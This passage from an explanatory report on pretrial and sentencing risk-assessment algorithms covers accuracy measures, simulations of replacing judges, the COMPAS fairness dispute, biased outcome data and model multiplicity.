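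Researchers therefore usually report the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin flip would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Suppose seven people leave jail. Two of them, with scores of 5 and 3, are arrested again. The other five, with scores of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, are not. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives ten pairs. The person with a 5 outscores four of the five, and the person with a 3 outscores three. The score ranks seven pairs out of ten correctly, so the AUC is 0.70.

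The AUC covers all possible thresholds, which is convenient for comparing tools, but a court has to choose one threshold. If it treats scores of 5 and 6 as high risk, it flags two people, one of whom has a new arrest, and misses the person with a 3, who also has one. If it starts at 3 instead, it flags both people who have new arrests and two who do not.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so real tools do about as well as the score in the invented example. A review of sentencing tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found AUC values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

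Individual counties vary more than the pretrial range suggests. In McLean County, the PSA's AUC was 0.70 for failure to appear, 0.67 for new arrests and 0.61 for the violence flag. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson) found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 in 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reported the weakest result, with an AUC of 0.63 for new arrests and only 0.55 for failure to appear. It advised the county to stop using the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions.

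These studies may understate how well the PSA ranks people. If judges jail the riskiest people with high scores, only the safer ones remain in the data, and high scorers as a group appear less risky than they are. Greiner and colleagues knew of no established statistical method for including the people who stayed in jail.

The labels researchers attach to AUC values can mislead. Under the convention Zottola and colleagues use, values from 0.64 to 0.70 are "good" and values of 0.71 or above are "excellent". A tool with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks about 29 pairs in 100 in the wrong order.

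### What a high score means for one person

A defendant with a high score has a more pressing question than how well the tool ranks pairs of people, namely how often such a score is followed by the outcome. That depends heavily on how common the outcome is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70:

| Share of all people who have the outcome | Share of "high-risk" people who have it |
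|---|---|
| 50% | about 70% |
| 10% | about 25% |
| 3% | about 10% |

This matters most for violent crime. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin write that police typically arrest less than 1% to 3% of released people for a violent crime before trial. If the rate is 3%, about nine in ten people labelled high-risk would have no such arrest.

Violent arrests were more common in McLean County, at 5.5%. The rate was about 13% for people with the violence flag and 4% for those without it. These figures imply that roughly one person in six had a flag and that people without one accounted for about 60% of the violent arrests.

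A flag that triples the estimated risk is still informative. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that the tools do much better than chance, in reply to critics who call violence too rare to predict. The McLean figures support them. The disagreement is largely about what a court does with the information. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* limits its conclusion to decisions that require high confidence about an individual, such as jailing someone to prevent a crime. A 13% risk may be a good reason for closer supervision but is a much weaker reason for jail.

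### Calibration

A tool is well calibrated if its percentages match what happens. Among people to whom it gives a 20% chance of a new arrest, for example, about 20% are arrested again. Calibration and ranking are separate qualities. If a well-calibrated tool's estimates were all doubled, the order of people and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but the percentages would be twice as high as they should be. Conversely, a tool that gave everyone in McLean County a 15.5% chance of a new arrest would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

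Even a well-calibrated score cannot identify which individuals will have the outcome. Of ten people scored at 30%, about three will be arrested again, but all ten have the same score.

The PSA reports a score from 1 to 6, not a percentage, so a judge has to know the local rate of new arrests at each score. In McLean County the rate rose from 4% at a score of 1 to 30% at a score of 6. In Pennington County it rose from 14% to 50%. The imaginary man's score of 5 would correspond to a rate of about 25% in McLean and 49% in Pennington.

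Some of the gap comes from how the two counties counted. Greiner and colleagues had only McLean's own records and could not obtain arrest data for the rest of Illinois. Pennington's data covered only people released on a promise to return, and staff recorded whichever came first, a missed hearing or a new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies measure calibration. This omission is serious because a court that sets a threshold at a given level of risk needs the percentages to be right.

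### Why the formulas are simple

Nearly all the tools in use resemble the PSA. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, outside reconstructions suggest that even COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool whose owner discloses little about it, is close to a weighted sum. More advanced machine learning finds complicated patterns and does best with rich material such as text, images and sound. Pretrial tools usually work from only a few facts about age, charges and criminal history, and simulations have given conflicting results on whether advanced methods predict crime any better from them.

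Simple scores are also practical. Bechtel and colleagues describe pretrial offices with heavy caseloads and little time between arrest and first hearing. The strongest predictors are mostly from criminal history, which staff can look up without interviewing anyone. A short list of points also lets a defence lawyer find a mistake. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the result for each of the nine factors on every report, and forbids staff to add up the points by hand because they might make errors.

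Simple scores lose some accuracy. In McLean County, one input to the failure-to-appear score, missed hearings in the past two years, correlated more closely with missing court again than the full score did.

### In what sense the formula is consistent

The PSA always returns the same scores for the same nine answers, so the formula itself adds no noise. But people supply the answers, and their choices can affect the result.

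Suppose the imaginary man has pleaded guilty in his open theft case and is waiting to be sentenced. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts the case as a pending charge in places where cases end at sentencing, so he keeps his 7 points on the new-arrest scale. In places where cases end with the plea, it counts the case as a conviction. He then loses the 3 points for a pending charge, and the new conviction adds none because he already has a misdemeanour conviction. His total falls to 4 and his score falls from 5 to 3, although his conduct is the same in both places.

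Each jurisdiction also draws up its own list of violent offences, and staff must sometimes interpret unclear records from other states. Little is known about how often two officers would score the same file differently. Bechtel and colleagues call the research on this for pretrial tools "slim to nonexistent".

The formula can also produce odd results when staff apply it correctly. Suppose the man leaves jail, turns 23, misses a hearing in the new case, and is arrested on the resulting warrant. If the prosecutor does not charge the missed hearing as a new crime, staff rescore him using his age at the latest arrest. The second missed hearing adds a point to his new-arrest total, but turning 23 removes two. His failure-to-appear score rises from 4 to 5, while his new-arrest score falls from 5 to 4. Everyone with the same answers would get the same scores, but few judges would consider him safer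 to release after he missed another hearing.

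## What would happen if the algorithm decided alone

If a formula such as the PSA forecasts better than judges do, letting judges ignore it leads to either more missed hearings and new crimes or more needless detention. Several researchers have tried to estimate this harm by simulating a court in which an algorithm decides every case.

### The argument for replacing the judge

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue in *Noise* that formulas beat people largely because they are consistent. Their error equation adds bias² and noise². A formula has no noise, so it does better than a group of judges unless its bias² is larger than the judges' bias² and noise² combined. Even a crude formula may do better if the judges disagree enough. A formula also gives defendants with the same record the same result.

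Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who co-wrote the best-known study of bail algorithms, has argued that a biased algorithm is easier to fix than a biased person. An auditor can run a formula on thousands of invented defendants, changing one fact at a time to see which results change. If a weight is wrong, a single correction applies to every later case. People are harder to inspect. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) analyses bail decisions by 265 judges. To correct any bias among them, an auditor would have to study each judge separately, using whatever cases that judge happened to hear, and then persuade each one to change.

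Experiments that give people and algorithms the same facts offer some support for letting the algorithm decide alone. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who had found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. The new participants also matched the algorithm, but on three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each prediction whether they had been right, and judges rarely get immediate feedback either. But the participants were not judges, and they could not pick up extra information in a courtroom.

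### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Comparing an algorithm with real judges is hard. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the main obstacle: when a judge detains a defendant, court records cannot show whether that defendant would have misbehaved if released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60, and 12 of them reoffend, a rate of 20%. An analyst who assumes the other 40 carry the same risk will expect 8 of them to reoffend if released. But the judge may have had a reason for jailing those 40, such as threats that a prosecutor mentioned aloud but nobody entered in the data. If their true risk is 50%, 20 of them would reoffend if released.

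This mistake can make a harmful algorithm look useful. The algorithm might release the 40 and, to keep the jail population constant, jail 40 people with worse records whom the judge had released. Of this second group, 12 (30%) reoffended. On the analyst's assumption, the exchange prevents 12 offences and causes 8, so crime falls by 4. But if the first group's true risk is 50%, the exchange causes 20 offences, and crime rises by 8.

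The assumption can also be too pessimistic. If the judge was reacting to an irrelevant cue, the 40 in jail might have been safer to release than the 60 who went home. This judge's cases alone cannot show how many of the 40 would have offended if released, which could be any number from none to 40.

Other judges' cases can narrow the range. If the court assigns cases at random, a more lenient judge should see a similar group of 100 people. Say this judge releases 90 of them, and 24 reoffend. The total for all 100 must then be between 24 and 34, depending on how many of the last 10 would have reoffended. The first judge's released defendants account for 12 of that total, so between 12 and 22 of the 40 jailed defendants would have reoffended. Their risk is therefore 30% to 55%, and the analyst's 20% was too low. Real studies need thousands of cases so that chance differences between the judges'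 caseloads average out.

Researchers can replace the range with a single estimate if they assume more. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, extend the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In the example, going from 60 releases to 90 adds 12 offences, or 0.4 per release. Extending that trend to 100 releases gives a total of 28 offences. If the last 10 people are much more dangerous than expected from the trend, the estimate will be too low.

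### Aims other than the predicted outcome

Knowing every outcome would still not be enough to show that the algorithm decides better, because a judge may have aims that the algorithm's predictions don't cover. For example, a judge worried about violence might jail a man accused of beating his partner and release a shoplifter who is more likely to miss court. Those decisions would look wrong if missed hearings were the only measure. Judges may also go easier on young defendants or try to avoid widening racial gaps. An algorithm that leaves out these aims has less to balance, so it can outperform the judge on the outcome it predicts while making the court's decisions worse.

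### The New York simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed both difficulties using bail cases from New York City, where about 758,000 arrests led to a decision on pretrial release between November 2008 and November 2013. New York suited the study because judges rotated through shifts in the city's courthouses and lawyers had little influence over which judge heard a case, so assignment within a given courtroom and shift was close to random. State law also required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so it was clearer than elsewhere what they were supposed to predict.

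The algorithm used only information that judges had at the hearing. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, it built many decision trees one after another, each built to reduce the errors of the trees before it. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before and, if so, how often. This lets the algorithm find combinations of facts that the PSA would miss by simply adding points.

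To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants with mixed records, and 18 miss court. A strict judge with a similar caseload releases 80, and 14 miss court. The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and jails the 10 with the highest predicted risk. Because the lenient judge released those 10, the analyst knows whether they missed court. If 6 of them did, then 12 of the 80 people the algorithm would release missed court, two fewer than under the strict judge.

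This comparison can test what happens when an algorithm jails people whom judges released, but not what happens when it releases people whom even lenient judges jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the method depends on cases where the human decision-makers disagree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there is no record of how such defendants behave when released.

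The study's main figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and decides whom to release. "Crime" in these figures means failure to appear. The algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. A court could not have both reductions in full. Every other category of crime also fell in the simulation, including violent crime.

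In Rambachan and Ludwig's sample of the same New York cases, judges released 72 of every 100 defendants, and about 11 of those 72 missed court. A 24.7% reduction in missed court dates would lower the 11 to about 8. Alternatively, a 41.9% reduction in jailing would lower the number in jail from 28 to about 16, so about 12 more people would go home.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities, though not every accurate algorithm would necessarily do so. The judges were not a neutral baseline. In Rambachan and Ludwig's data, they released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that two-thirds of the gap in New York came from judges treating Black and white defendants with the same risk of misconduct differently.

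### What the simulated gains depend on

To achieve either headline figure, the algorithm would have to release some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records, the step that went wrong in the example of the 100 defendants. A large error is less likely because, in the comparison of lenient and strict judges, the algorithm also did better on outcomes the court had recorded. But the exact size of the gains still depends on how closely the jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same record, and the gains would disappear if the jailed defendants were risky enough.

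Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, identifies further assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of all the judges. To conclude from the pooled decisions that judges predict badly, one has to assume that all judges weigh missed hearings against detention in the same way, that this weighting is the same for every kind of defendant, and that private information does not vary from judge to judge. Level noise and pattern noise are good reasons to doubt the first two assumptions.

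### Finding the judges who make mistakes

Rambachan therefore tested each judge separately, looking for defendants whose risk the judge had ranked in the wrong order. A judge who predicts accurately will jail defendants above some level of risk and release those below it, so the released defendants should misbehave less often than the jailed ones would have if released.

The judge with 100 identical defendants jailed 40 people whose risk was at most 55%. Suppose the same judge released people with a worse record, and 60% of them reoffended. Private information cannot justify these decisions, because the true risk of the jailed group was at most 55%, whatever the judge knew about them. Different aims could justify the decisions only if the judge cared, for its own sake, about one of the facts that distinguish the two groups.

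Rambachan had to decide which facts judges might care about for reasons other than risk. Different versions of the test included no such facts, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. Everything else in the record could matter only as evidence of risk. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that the results depend on this choice. Suppose some defendants are the only carers for a child, which the data do not record. If they are more likely to miss court and the judge is more reluctant to jail them, the test could wrongly count the judge's mercy as a bad prediction.

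The test covered the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Roughly half failed. Some judges would fail by chance with so many tests, and after a correction for this, between 20% and 32% still failed, depending on the version of the test. The published estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes therefore rests on 5 judges out of 25. This is a cautious minimum for those 25, because the test detects only errors that no permitted aim or private information could explain. The city's less busy judges might be better or worse. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed hearings, at least 64% of the 25 failed.

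Judges erred by reacting too little to differences in risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. For every judge who failed, the largest error involved people in the two lowest or two highest of ten bands of predicted risk, and in most cases the defendants were Black. No judge failed in the middle bands. The prediction model had an AUC of 0.69, which is within the usual range for pretrial tools. It could still expose mistakes because they were at the extremes, where even a moderately good ranking separates people clearly.

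### Replacing every decision or only the mistaken ones

Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who had failed. The results, detailed in a 2022 draft of the paper, depend on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed hearing, which is the ratio J/R from the earlier discussion of thresholds. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so Rambachan compares the worst results consistent with the data for the algorithm and for the judges.

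| Decisions the algorithm takes over | Result compared with the judges |
|---|---|
| All of them | Better at most values of J/R, but no better or worse when J/R is between 0.3 and 0.8 |
| Only those in the lowest and highest risk bands | At least as good at every value, and up to 20% better |

At some values of J/R, replacing every judge's decision with the algorithm's made the worst-case result up to 25% worse. A J/R between 0.3 and 0.8 corresponds to jailing people whose risk is above a threshold between 23% and 44%. This is the range in which the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did, which suggests that the judges were already aiming for a similar balance.

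Rambachan's explanation is that replacing judges entirely corrects their mistakes about the safest and riskiest defendants, but also imposes the policymaker's view of how strict to be and discards whatever the judges know about the defendants in the middle. When the policymaker and the judges largely agree on how strict to be, imposing the policymaker's view changes little, and the loss of the judges' knowledge can outweigh the corrected mistakes. Part of the algorithm's advantage when they disagree comes from enforcing a different level of strictness, which a court could try to achieve by instructing its judges, without any better forecasts.

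Replacing judges who had passed the test could also make the worst-case result worse. Rambachan's evidence therefore supports a narrower proposal than the one this section began with. An algorithm would decide the cases with the lowest and highest predicted risk, and judges would decide the rest. This gives up part of the argument from consistency, because decisions about defendants in the middle would still depend on which judge they got. It also treats low-risk and high-risk defendants alike, although releasing a low-risk person automatically is much easier to defend than jailing a high-risk person without a hearing.

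### From simulation to courtroom

Rambachan and Ludwig describe fully replacing judges with an algorithm as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep making the final decision. A court that tried full replacement would encounter several things the simulations leave out.

New York judges could release a defendant outright, set bail or refuse it, but both studies reduced the result to released or detained. Many people were in jail because they could not pay bail. An algorithm deciding alone would have to either set a bail amount, in which case the defendant's finances would affect the outcome, or order detention directly, which the law may not allow. The rule that Rambachan simulated also sorted defendants by race and age before applying a threshold, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the tools courts use leave race out.

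People would also adapt to the algorithm. A simulation treats the charge as fixed, but prosecutors choose the charge, so a bail algorithm that used it could shift influence to them, as the federal sentencing guidelines did. The law can also change. New York restricted the use of bail in 2019, so the mix of defendants its judges can legally detain now differs from the mix in the 2008–13 data.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) discuss an algorithm that the University of Chicago Crime Lab built for New York City with support from the Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation. Judges in the city now have a tool that recommends whether to release a defendant, but they do not have to follow it. A study by the Data Collaborative for Justice, reported in Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, found that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation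 for release when the defendant was Black. The simulated reduction in racial disparities assumes that judges follow every recommendation.

Supporters of replacement could reply that this is a reason to take the decision away from judges. Angelova and colleagues give them some support. They found that most judges in another city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In the Dane County trial, however, the risk score alone did worse than the judge.

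Replacing judges with an algorithm would also weaken one of the main arguments for doing so, which is that an algorithm's errors are easy to measure. Researchers could estimate the risk posed by jailed defendants in New York only because lenient judges had released similar people. If one algorithm decided every case, everyone above its risk threshold would go to jail, and the court would have no new evidence about whether they needed to be there. An error that made a harmless group look dangerous could last indefinitely. The court could detect it only by releasing some of those people at random or by leaving some cases to human judges who disagree with one another.

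## The errors and disparities that algorithms add

A formula that overrates the risk of one kind of defendant repeats the error in every similar case, whereas a judge who does so harms only the people in that judge's courtroom, and other judges may err the other way. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) points out that one automated system can replace thousands of officials, each with their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary.

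An error of this kind occurred in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the commercial risk score COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Anyone who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk as a group. The developer offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. A single correction can fix a formula everywhere, as Mullainathan argues, but somebody has to notice the error and decide to correct it.

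### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, used the Broward scores to test whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* contrasted Borden, a young Black woman with a high-risk score and no new charges two years later, with Prater, a white man with a low-risk score who was by then serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. Two cases prove little, so the reporters also matched thousands of scores to court and jail records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters counted 5 or more as high risk, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Their counts give these rates:

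| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| High-risk label among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a high-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high-risk (45% against 23%). Some critics thought the cut-off score of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the ratio grew to about three to one.

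In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe, rejected the finding of racial bias. It relied on the figures in the last row of the table, where roughly six in ten people with a high-risk label had a new arrest, whatever their race. A judge could therefore read the label the same way for everyone. Statisticians call this property predictive parity.

The arrest rates in the table are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its two-year data, which left too many people with new arrests in the sample. The mistake has much less effect on the error rates that ProPublica stressed, because each of those covers only people with a new arrest or only people without one.

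### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides had done their sums correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects their figures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who have the outcome, such as a new arrest. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool labels high risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom it labels low risk. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who have the outcome.

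Two invented groups of 100 people show where the equation comes from. In group A, 50 people will have a new arrest, and in group B, 30 will. The tool has the same FNR and PPV in both groups. An FNR of 0.4 means that it labels 60% of the people who will have a new arrest as high risk, which is 30 people in A and 18 in B. A PPV of 0.6 means that these correct labels are 60% of all its high-risk labels, so it also wrongly labels 20 people in A and 12 in B as high risk. Group A has 50 people who will not have a new arrest, and group B has 70, so the false positive rate is 20/50 = 0.40 in A and 12/70 = 0.17 in B.

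This calculation applies to any two groups, racial or otherwise, however the tool works. If the groups have different base rates and the tool has the same PPV in both, their false positive rates or false negative rates must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that are probabilities. They wanted a score to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted people who have the outcome to get the same average score, y, in both groups, and people who do not have it to get the same average score, x, in both groups. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so:

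p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too. The one exception is a perfect forecast, where x is 0 and y is 1, so the left side is undefined. A score can nearly meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the forecast is nearly perfect.

The theorem applies to human decision-makers too. A judge whose forecasts were equally reliable for both groups would also make unequal errors, so the gap ProPublica found does not show that COMPAS was less fair than the judges who used it. But an unavoidable gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives people with a high-risk label the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the difference between the longest and shortest penalties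 multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months in jail, Black defendants in Broward who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. If the label brought help instead of punishment, the same gap would benefit the Black defendants.

Criminal history explains only part of the difference. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, charge and number of prior offences, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

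An agency can choose which inequality to accept, but each choice has a drawback. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping PPV equal, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Letting PPV differ slightly between the groups would result in far fewer misses. A county could do this by setting a different threshold for each group, but two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

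### How old disparities enter a score

These calculations take the base rates as given, but the rates come from arrest records, which miss much crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

Suppose 40% of released people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are then 20% and 10%, and a tool that predicts arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. A validation study would find the tool well calibrated, because it would check the scores against the same arrest records. This makes the problem harder to detect than unequal error rates, which show up in the data.

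Heavy policing can raise the score a second time, because people from the first neighbourhood also have longer criminal records. If high scores then lead to closer supervision, officers will find more offences, and the next version of the tool will learn from the resulting arrests. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) warn of such feedback loops in tools that predict rearrest.

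Leaving race out of the formula does not prevent these disparities, because other facts, such as age, carry some of the same information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger. In the COMPAS data, people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged people to get a medium or high score, even after ProPublica adjusted for prior crimes, race and sex.

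Algorithms that rely on records of past service use can underestimate or overestimate people's needs or risks. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how much care they needed. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races because they had received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their need. In child protection, a tool could instead overestimate the risk posed by poorer parents. If it uses records from public clinics and benefits offices, it will miss a parent who pays privately for addiction treatment, while a poorer parent with the same addiction will be rated as a higher risk.

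Better outcome records help somewhat. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates, because this outcome depends less on how many police a neighbourhood has. The prison service in Catalonia, which Singh and Castillo studied, counts people as reoffenders only if they return to prison to serve a new sentence. This excludes baseless arrests, but it still misses reoffenders the police never caught.

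Making decisions more consistent does not remove disparities between groups and can create them. If one judge jails 10% of defendants and another jails 50%, but each treats two ethnic groups alike, both groups go to jail at the same average rate, 30%. If a formula then replaces the judges and jails 40% of one group and 20% of the other, it removes the 40-point difference between judges but creates a 20-point gap between the groups. The federal sentencing guidelines worked in a similar way when they required every judge to punish crack cocaine more heavily than powder.

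Algorithms can also reduce disparities. In the New York bail simulation, an algorithm could reduce both racial disparities and crime. The effect on disparities depends on the formula and on who follows it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research on Kentucky, where a risk score helped white defendants more than Black defendants, though the score was no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties.

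### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even with perfect records, developers would still have to choose one model, and several often perform equally well on the data. If two models each misjudge 30 people in 100, they could agree about everyone, by misjudging the same 30, or disagree about as many as 60, by misjudging different people. Researchers use the term model multiplicity for the existence of different but equally good models. They also call it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

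The model an agency uses can depend on trivial things, such as which past cases happened to be in the training sample. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical prediction, concludes that relying on one model exposes some patients to results determined by a random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the software's random choices during training.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured the problem by training their own models on the Broward defendants' data rather than testing COMPAS itself. They drew 101 random samples from the same training cases, fitted a model to each by the same method, and calculated how often two of the models would give a person the same label. This figure is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. It was below 0.7 for around half of the people and close to 0.5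 for nearly a quarter, whose labels were effectively random. Arbitrariness was about the same for Black and white defendants.

Singh and Castillo found much less disagreement in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi has informed decisions about parole and prison conditions since 2009. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple point-scoring models, all nearly equally accurate. Two of these models, picked at random, gave the same result for 91% of people. For roughly 30% of people, at least one of the 78 gave a different result from the rest. The models weighted the same facts quite differently, but most of the disagreement concerned people near the threshold.

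Singh and Castillo probably got the better result partly because they restricted what the models could do. For example, signs of progress in prison could never raise a score, and all the models had to have similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. Cooper and colleagues used a more flexible kind of model with no such limits. An agency therefore cannot assume either figure applies to its own tool.

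Comparing only high and low labels also misses some of the variation. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites research in which risk scores varied by more than 10% for at least 82% of people in each of three datasets. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that the variation is greatest near the threshold and disproportionately affects minority groups, though the Broward data did not show a racial difference.

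A similar problem arises when an agency has a fixed number of places, such as in a family support programme. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that giving the places to different sets of people can do nearly equal good.

An agency that picks one of many equally good models makes a single arbitrary choice that applies to everyone, whereas a court that assigns judges at random makes a new one for each defendant. Under the agency's model, people with identical records get identical results, which removes noise in the ordinary sense. But a prisoner near the threshold may be labelled high-risk only because the developers kept one model and discarded another. A defendant can at least learn that other judges are more lenient, but nobody outside the development team will normally see the discarded models.

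Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. They tested it on people released in 2019, comparing it with single models that they had fitted for accuracy alone:

| | Single models (average) | Lowest score from 78 models |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43% | 28% |
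| False negative rate | 17% | 31% |

The policy spares many people a wrong label, but it misses nearly twice as many of those who return to prison. Part of its success may not carry over to other tools, because the training data for the most recent years contained only people who had reoffended. This pushed the models towards predicting a return to prison, and taking the lowest score partly offsets this bias. The existing RisCanvi tool made the opposite mistake and missed 84% of those who returned. Cooper and colleagues suggest giving no prediction when the models disagree too much. A judge could then decide those cases without a score.

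Multiplicity also lets developers search equally accurate models for a fairer one. Singh and Castillo cut the largest gap in error rates between groups to about 5 percentage points while losing at most about 1% on their measure of accuracy. However, people under 30 returned to prison more often than older people (50% against 36%), so by Chouldechova's equation, if the error rates are nearly equal, a high-risk label must be right more often for the younger group.

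### One model used everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it misclassifies. They object to such decisions being repeated across many institutions. If the institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, they may all shut out the same person for no good reason.

Suppose five officials decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing an applicant. The chance that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on one model with a 20% chance of misjudging the applicant, that chance rises to 1 in 5.

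The argument applies most directly to jobs and loans, because an applicant can try another employer or bank, while a defendant cannot choose another bail court. But people come before the justice system more than once, and American courts use risk scores at every stage where they decide whether someone goes free. If one judge misjudges a person at a bail hearing, another judge may reach a different view at sentencing. But if both judges rely on the same score, the same misleading entry in the person's record can count against them each time. Moving to another county may not help either, because the Public Safety Assessment assigns points the same way everywhere.

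Using several different models would restore some of these second chances, but it would also bring back the unequal treatment of similar cases that algorithms were meant to end. The objection holds only when the model excludes someone for a bad reason, because equal treatment requires applying a good reason everywhere.

### Whether to use such predictions at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the flaws of predictive optimisation are too general for better engineering to fix. They define the term as using machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and then basing a decision on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other sources, they concluded that these flaws cancel the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that sellers promise. They would treat every use as illegitimate until the developer shows how it avoids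 the flaws.

A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Narayanan, a co-author, gives the example of two students likely to drop out of college, one because of failing grades and the other to run a start-up that already has investors. They may have the same risk score, but tutoring would help only the first. Similarly, the families with the highest scores in a child protection system are not necessarily the ones an investigator's visit would help most.

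Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Detaining people for crimes they might commit arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, even if error rates are equal across races. Detention also does more harm than courts tend to assume. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention could be justified only by an extremely high risk of serious crime, higher than any existing tool can identify.

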